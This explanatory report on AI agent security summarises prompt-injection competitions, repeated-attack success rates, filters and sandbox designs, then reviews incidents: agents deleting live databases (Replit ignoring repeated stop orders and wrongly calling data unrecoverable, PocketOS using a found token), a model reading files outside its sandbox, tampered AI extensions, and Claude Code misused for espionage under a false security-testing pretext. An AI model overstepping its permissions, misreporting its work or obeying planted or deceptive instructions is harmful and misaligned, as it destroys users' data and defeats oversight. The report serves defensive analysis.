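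*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The average success rate was 27.1% for instructions planted in outside material and 5.7% for those given to the agent directly. (These can't be shares of all attempts, because 62,000 is 3.4% of 1.8 million.) On a selected set of attacks, the success rate for most models approached 100% within ten tries.

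*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with a harder goal. Participants had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 3.2% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

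Those rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action, because a successful attack also had to pass a check on the agent's reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and passed the check in about 53% of those, which gives 8.5%. But the competition also made attacks easier than they are in practice, because participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real ones work.

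The researchers replayed 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and the attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the least resistant models rarely worked on the most resistant ones. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need a new idea for each target.

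### One attempt and many attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of success over many attempts. If each attempt independently works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300.

How much an attacker gains from repeating an attack depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose an agent always obeys the attacker in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The attack's average success rate is 1%, but repeating it in the same scenario doesn't help. Real results fall between this extreme and full independence. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the chance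 of success would have reached 98% after only 20. In some scenarios, all 200 attempts must therefore have failed.

Which figure matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants this library's password has to keep trying the same agent, and somebody may notice. If any password will do, the attacker can plant one instruction where 10,000 agents will read it, and about ten will follow it even if the success rate is only 0.1%.

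### Results from 2026

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests. (Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.) Gray Swan, the company behind Dziemian and colleagues' competition, tested the model on 1,804 attacks from its contests that had worked well across models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, the chance with 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%.

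The comparison is not quite even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with some of Anthropic's general safety filters switched on, and other companies' models as released to the public, with whatever safeguards those include. Old attacks also become less useful as a test. The Decoder reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. The figure in the later system card, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, is 4.8%.

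Gray Swan has also built an automated attacker that improves with practice. It trained the attacker on the same scenarios it later used for the test, which gave the attacker a large advantage. The table shows how Fable 5.1 did against it in coding and in computer use, where an agent works through screenshots and mouse clicks. The browser test used attacks first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. "Scenarios" counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

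| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off (%) | Successful attempts, safeguards on (%) | Scenarios, safeguards off | Scenarios, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26 | 2.05 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87 | 12.80 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
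| Browser | 10 | 2.64 | 0 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The first two rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Only the attacker changed. Longer training on more varied attacks raised its success rate sixfold. Against Opus 5, the rate rose from 2.7% to 91%. A low rate can therefore mean the attacker was weak. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since real attackers usually can't practise on their exact target and risk detection each time they try.

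Fable 5.1's coding results include answers from two models. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as a possible cyberattack, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and all the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. The filter was a safeguard against one kind of misuse, but it exposed users to a model that was easier to hijack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter may have passed on the most dangerous requests, so the results don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

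### Coding agents and browsing agents

Researchers disagree about which kind of agent is safest. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 4.8% for agents with other tools. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found coding agents more vulnerable than browser agents. None of 140 attacks on multi-step browser tasks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. As coding agents, the same models obeyed up to 100% of the time when attackers planted instructions in "skills", which are packages of guidance that agents load for particular jobs.

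Saban argues that developers have trained models hardest against browser attacks, which have had the most attention, and that this resistance doesn't carry over to other attacks. Skills are also supposed to contain instructions, so malicious instructions in them are harder for a model to recognise. However, Saban wrote the attacks by hand and argues that the high success rates in earlier papers came largely from machine-optimised attack text. Attacks of that kind might succeed in browser tasks, where none of Saban's did.

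The user's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) placed hostile text in repositories and varied what the user asked the agent to do. In all four combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often, and agents raised the fewest alarms, when the user asked them to run the project's tests. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination, and the two Codex combinations, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, were the least. Running tests is a routine request that already involves executing the project's code, which is probably why a malicious command stands out less.

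### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks to treat outside text as information rather than instructions. This training seems to matter more than general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attacks, and with 13 models the link could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. A newer version of a model can be much more resistant. Gemini 3 Pro followed the instructions in 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

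Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), however, reports that the model got worse at resisting hostile instructions in text that users paste in themselves. When a developer copies an error message from a website into the conversation, the model receives it as part of the user's message and has to work out which parts the user intends as instructions.

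A resistant model may also stop working when it meets an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested current models on hidden text that people had planted on GitHub. Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Some of these refusals had another cause, because six of Opus's and four of Sonnet's remained after the researchers removed the hidden text. In 24 other runs, Sonnet 5.5 finished the task and warned about the planted instruction. Refusing protects the library's password, but it also lets a stranger add a hidden sentence to a bug report to stop the agent from handling it.

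The stronger models all resisted in one of these two ways. The attack worked in some runs with another model, and the agent contacted the attacker's server or applied labels the attacker had chosen. The paper warns that small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new report, and that strangers can reach an agent most easily through these reports.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) also measured security and usefulness together. Attacks succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 in 23.3% of cases and against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 in 16.7%, but Codex completed 70.0% of its tasks under attack and Claude Code 36.7%. If there were 30 cases, as in the paper's other tests, Claude Code resisted two more attacks and completed ten fewer tasks. The difference in security could easily be chance, but the difference in usefulness probably isn't. These are older models. The agents also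 differ in many ways, so resisting attacks may not explain the whole gap in completed tasks.

### Filters

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that inspects an agent's inputs or outputs. Anthropic uses both kinds. One checks the results of each tool call for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The other, the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, checks the model's proposed actions, so an attack has to get past both filters.

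In the coding tests, which used only the first kind, the filter cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% of attempts to 13%. But the attacker still eventually succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38. Against Opus 5, the rate per attempt fell from 91% to 18%, and the attacker still eventually succeeded in all 40 scenarios. A filter like this helps a lot against an attacker who gets one try, but very little if the attacker can make 200 attempts without being caught.

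Both filters together did better in the browser test, where no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. That result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios. More importantly, the attacks were not designed to beat the filters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against attackers who adapted to them, and Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attackers can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

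Simple filters can completely block a narrow class of attack. Much of the hidden text on GitHub sits in comments that the website doesn't display. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found that deleting these comments before the model reads the page stops every attack hidden in them, but also removes every legitimate hidden instruction, such as a note to contributors in a project's bug report template. An attacker could respond by writing the instruction in plain view, where a person might notice it.

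### Asking a person for permission

A permission prompt helps only if the user reads it and can tell that the action is bad. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that most people ignored the permissions an app requested during installation, and that few understood them. A developer approving commands knows more than a typical phone user, but also sees many more requests.

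Dziemian and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible reason for a harmful action, and that the full record of what it did is usually too long and complicated for a person to check. The test-running attacks in *Beyond the Payload* would be especially hard to catch by asking the user for approval, because a user who has just asked an agent to run the tests will presumably approve the command that runs them. Approval prompts are probably most useful for rare and recognisable actions, such as sending money or deleting a database.

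### Limits on tools, networks and files

Other defences limit the harm an agent can do when the model obeys hostile text, for instance by removing one of Willison's three conditions for a data leak. The attack success rates above don't measure this benefit, because they count whether the agent took the harmful action in an environment where that action was possible. A single percentage would not be very informative anyway, because the benefit depends on what the limits remove.

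Removing a tool also prevents an agent from doing work that needs it. An agent without an internet connection can't download a missing software package or read current documentation. A sandbox may also have unintended gaps. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners found the model reading files outside its sandbox, and then found that Fable 5 had used the same gap. Nobody had planted an instruction, but a hijacked agent could use such a gap too.

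### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which researchers there proposed in 2025 with colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, separates the part of the system that chooses actions from the part that reads untrusted text. It works in three steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists which tools to use and in what order.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts the data that the program needs, such as a date. It has no tools.
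3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and blocks any use that the security rules forbid.

Suppose a user asks such a system to read a bug report, find the date that the booking form rejected, and add it to a list. If an attacker plants a request for the password in the report, it has no effect, because the program contains no step that opens the password file. This protection comes from the program's structure rather than the model's judgment, so it doesn't weaken as attackers get better at fooling the model. The attacker can still put a false date in the report.

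CaMeL makes agents less flexible. On AgentDojo, an agent using it completed somewhat fewer tasks than one without it, and somebody has to write the security rules. It suits coding especially poorly, because an agent that fixes a bug decides what to do next from error messages and other people's code, so a plan written before it has read any of them would often be wrong. Letting the agent revise the plan after reading them would again give untrusted text some influence over its actions. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless recommend designs of this kind, since training alone left every model in their competition open to attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

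### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests are short. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attacker controlled part of one source, such as a single email, and the agent had one turn to follow the attacker's instruction. A real attacker could spread an instruction over several messages, each harmless by itself, or watch how the agent responds and adjust. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an attack can also take effect later. The library's agent might save a false "rule" from a bug report on Monday and follow it on Friday while doing an unrelated job for someone else, and a test that ended on Monday would record no attack.

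It is also hard to test every combination of connected accounts. An agent with access to email, a calendar, a repository and a payment system has four places where it can read hostile text and four where it can do harm, so there are 16 combinations. With ten accounts there are 100. The benchmarks sample a few dozen scenarios, in which the harmful action is usually closely related to the task, and the computer-use results for Fable 5.1 are based on only 14 scenarios.

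## Reported accidents, hijacked agents and attacks

Incident reports describe real losses, whereas an agent that obeys a planted instruction in a benchmark moves money out of a simulated bank account. The reports cannot show how often real losses occur. The most useful ones also explain what the agent had permission to do and what its users changed afterwards.

### Agents that deleted live data

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 vibe coding an app with Replit's agent. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, even though SaaStr's team had told it eleven times, in capital letters, to stop making changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data because Replit used one database for both development and the finished app,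 which the team had not realised.

Those warnings were only text in a prompt, and Replit had no setting that could enforce them. The agent also wrongly said that nobody could recover the data, which almost stopped the team from trying, but they eventually got it back. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development one by default. Users would also get a one-click restore and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything.

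On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live platform for the engineer Alexey Grigorev's DataTalks.Club courses while moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what already exists. That file was still on Grigorev's old laptop, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and started to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it an archive from the laptop. The agent loaded the old list from the archive and had Terraform delete everything on it, including the course platform.

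The deletion removed two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Claude had earlier advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. He had seen the agent announce the deletion and let it continue because the explanation sounded logical, so a permission prompt might not have prevented the loss. He now runs every Terraform command himself, keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and uses a program to check each day that a backup works.

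PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system. It found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the live database at Railway, which hosted it. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said that one request had also deleted the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

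Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process did not make the choice clear. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by programs, such as the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway recovered all the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to those deletions too.

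In each of these cases, the user assumed a limit that did not exist, such as a separate database or a list containing only duplicates. The agent's mistakes mattered because nothing else protected the live data.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production company's server that reportedly erased months of work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another loss; junctions are links that make a folder stored in one place also appear in another. AI companies have also had trouble restricting their own models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

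### Disputes over whether AI caused an outage

Companies don't always agree with reporters about whether an agent was to blame. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to live systems.

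Both accounts can be true. The permissions determined how much damage was possible, and the agent chose the action that caused it. An engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a smaller repair, but there is no way to check.

The argument resumed in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Citing CNBC, it adds that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

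AI can also contribute to failures indirectly. In November 2026, outages hit American banks, airlines, Microsoft, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and NSA sources told Congress the outages happened because AI had found so many serious flaws that organisations installed more patches at once than their systems could handle. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain that this was not a cyberattack. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also traces some of the failures to patches for flaws that AI had found, while Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thinks the outages were probably unconnected.

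If the patching explanation is right, the outages happened because flaws were found faster than organisations could safely repair them. In that case, no agent misbehaved, and better permissions for agents would not have prevented the outages.

### Tampered tools and packages

Attackers have also tried to hijack developers' own agents. Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), a person told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request to the extension's public repository on 13 July 2025 and received administrator credentials. Version 1.84.0, released four days later, contained an instruction meant to make the assistant delete users' data. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but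 this total doesn't show how many of them received the tampered version.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with too much authority. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the next release automatically included it. A syntax error in the attacker's code stopped it from running, so AWS found no damage to customers. AWS replaced the credentials and published a clean version. Because the code never ran, the incident doesn't show whether the assistant would have followed the attacker's instructions.

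The attack on Nx did much more harm. Nx is a set of tools for building software that developers download from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that on 26 August 2025 attackers stole the Nx team's publishing token and released malicious versions of several packages, which remained available for four hours. On each computer where they were installed, these versions searched for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools already there, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories.

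TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 such repositories and over 20,000 files. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that, two days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to make some victims' private repositories public. A program running on the victim's computer can send requests to an AI tool as if it were the user, so the malicious packages did not need to disguise an instruction as a bug report. Nx has since replaced its stored publishing token with a system that checks where each release comes from, and it requires a person to approve every release.

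In February 2026, strangers reached a coding agent's publisher through its bug reports, much as in the example of the library's password. The makers of the agent, Cline, used an AI to sort new reports on GitHub. On 9 February, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed publicly that text in a report could hijack this AI and expose the credentials for publishing Cline. Eight days later, someone used a stolen credential to release a version that also installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant, on users' computers. Users downloaded this version about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available. The damage was small because OpenClaw is not malicious, but the same access could have been used to install malicious software. Cline's makers withdrew the version and changed how they authorise releases.

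Attacks on packages have continued at a larger scale. By May 2026, the security company SafeDep had reported that an attack called "Mini Shai-Hulud" had compromised 314 npm packages.

### How automatic installation spreads the harm

Most programs depend on packages that other people wrote, and those packages depend on others. When a developer installs a package, npm also installs its dependencies, often in their newest compatible versions, and any of them can run a script during installation. A malicious release can therefore run on the computer of someone who has never heard of the package, before anyone has read its code.

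Nx normally attached proof of origin to its releases. The malicious versions lacked it, which helped the team detect the attack, but npm installed them anyway. Nx's extension for Visual Studio Code also installed the malicious versions automatically, and the Nx team removed that feature the next morning. Nx has about six million installations a week. If they are spread evenly, about 143,000 fall in any four hours, though many of those would have fetched an older, safe version. Coding agents add to this exposure because they can install packages without a person choosing them.

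Waiting a day before installing new versions would have protected users from the malicious releases of Nx and Cline, but not from the tampered version of Amazon Q, which came out six days before AWS's public warning. Waiting also delays patches, and attackers exploit some flaws on the day they become public or earlier. A team that delays routine updates therefore needs a faster way to install urgent security fixes.

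### Attackers who use coding agents

In November 2025, Anthropic published the best-known report of an attack by agents. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers had told Claude the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few decisions per campaign. The company detected the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts, notified the victims and improved its detection.

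Outside researchers objected that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders normally use to check a report and search their own systems. They also asked how Anthropic had measured the AI's share of the work, and pointed out that the attackers relied mostly on widely available tools and seldom succeeded. Anthropic itself reported that Claude's output exaggerated its findings and sometimes included login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check it.

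Like the share of code that AI writes, the share of an attack that AI carries out is a poor measure of AI's effect. If people's time were the only limit, handing 80% of the work to AI would let the same group run five times as many campaigns, and handing over 90% would let it run ten times as many. The gain would be smaller if the group were also short of good targets or of people to read the stolen documents.

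Reports from 2026 describe less skilled attackers and more independent agents. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies this way. The agents did the technical work, but the attacker left obvious gaps in his own security. In September, Anthropic reported that lone operators could now run campaigns on a scale once associated with states (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes attackers who used agents for nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider.

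Speed is a recurring feature of these attacks. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a group of agents to compromise thousands of credentials in less than six hours. In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to run what the company considers the first fully automated cyberattack. Google also observed that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

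Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that AI would mainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. The attack in Google's case was fully automated, but it may not count as advanced because it left so many traces.

### New abilities or more speed and scale

The reports are stronger evidence of speed and scale than of new techniques. CircleID's *Cyberattackers Are Using AI Across More of the Kill Chain, Anthropic Reports* lists the stages that agents now automate: studying targets, exploiting flaws, stealing data and adapting malicious software. Skilled people did all of this before language models existed. To show a new ability, a report would have to describe an attack that experts with enough time could not have carried out.

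Breaking into 14 companies was well within the ability of a professional criminal, but it was presumably a new ability for a beginner. The use of old methods did not reduce the harm to the victims.

Cheaper attacks also make more victims worth attacking. An attack is worth attempting if its chance of success multiplied by the payoff from success exceeds its cost. For example, an attack that costs $20,000 in skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten is worthwhile only against victims worth more than $200,000 to the attacker. If agents cut the cost to $1,000, the threshold drops to $10,000, even if they succeed no more often. A public library that was not worth attacking before might then become a target.

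The traces Google found limit this somewhat. Spies who want to stay hidden in a network for a year have good reason to avoid an agent that leaves such traces. A thief who needs only a few hours may not care, unless the victim has a system that detects the attack and responds automatically.

### Causes compared

The table sorts the main cases by what allowed the harm. "Deliberate misuse" means that someone intended it.

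| Case | Excess permission | Missing backup or review | Planted instructions | Compromised dependency | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | Review | No | No | No |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Yes | Review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | Yes | Review | Sent directly to AI tools | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage with Claude Code, September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | Yes |
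| Kiro, December 2025 (disputed) | Yes | Review | No | No | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | Yes | Review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Yes | Both | No | No | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Both | No | No | No |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | Yes |

Every case with a known cause involved excess permissions. This is partly inevitable, since an agent cannot delete a database it cannot reach. But narrower tokens would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, however badly the agent misunderstood its task, and kept the attacker's code out of Amazon Q. The owners of these systems could have restricted the tokens without improving the AI.

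The remedy is less obvious in the two cases of pure misuse. In both, the attackers controlled the agent and wanted it to do harm, so limits set by its user offered no protection. The AI company can ban the account, and the victim can restrict what an intruder can reach, but neither can rely on the other to act in time.

### Bias in both directions

Some biases make agents look more dangerous than they are. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents whose AI-generated summaries can inflate counts of data loss. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although SaaStr recovered its records. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) refers to significant data loss, although Railway says the customer got everything back.

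An agent's odd behaviour also makes a better news story than a person's mistyped command. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, mentioned the Replit agent's apology in the headline. Companies that sell protection against agents have a reason to collect alarming cases, and an AI company's report on attackers also advertises its models' capabilities.

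Other biases hide incidents. A company that loses data in private has little reason to announce it, and one that must disclose an incident may understate it at first. AWS first described the tampering with Amazon Q as an "attempted" change that had not affected users. Two days later, its updated notice said that AWS had distributed the malicious code with the extension. Detailed accounts may also come mostly from people who recovered their data. SaaStr, Grigorev and PocketOS all did, and someone whose business had failed might have been less willing to write about it.

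AI companies can see some attacks in unusual detail because they can read what the attacker asked for and what the agent did. But they see only the attackers they detect on their own services, so their reports would not include a criminal running a freely available model on a private computer. They may also be reluctant to publicise misuse that their safeguards failed to stop.

Even a complete list of accidents can't give an accident rate without a count of successful runs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Codex alone has more than five million weekly users. If each gave it one task a week, that would be 260 million tasks a year, and 188 accidents would be one in about 1.4 million tasks. If only one accident in a thousand became public, the rate would be one in about 1,400. The public record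 is consistent with both rates, but a developer might readily accept the first and refuse the second for any agent that can reach live data.
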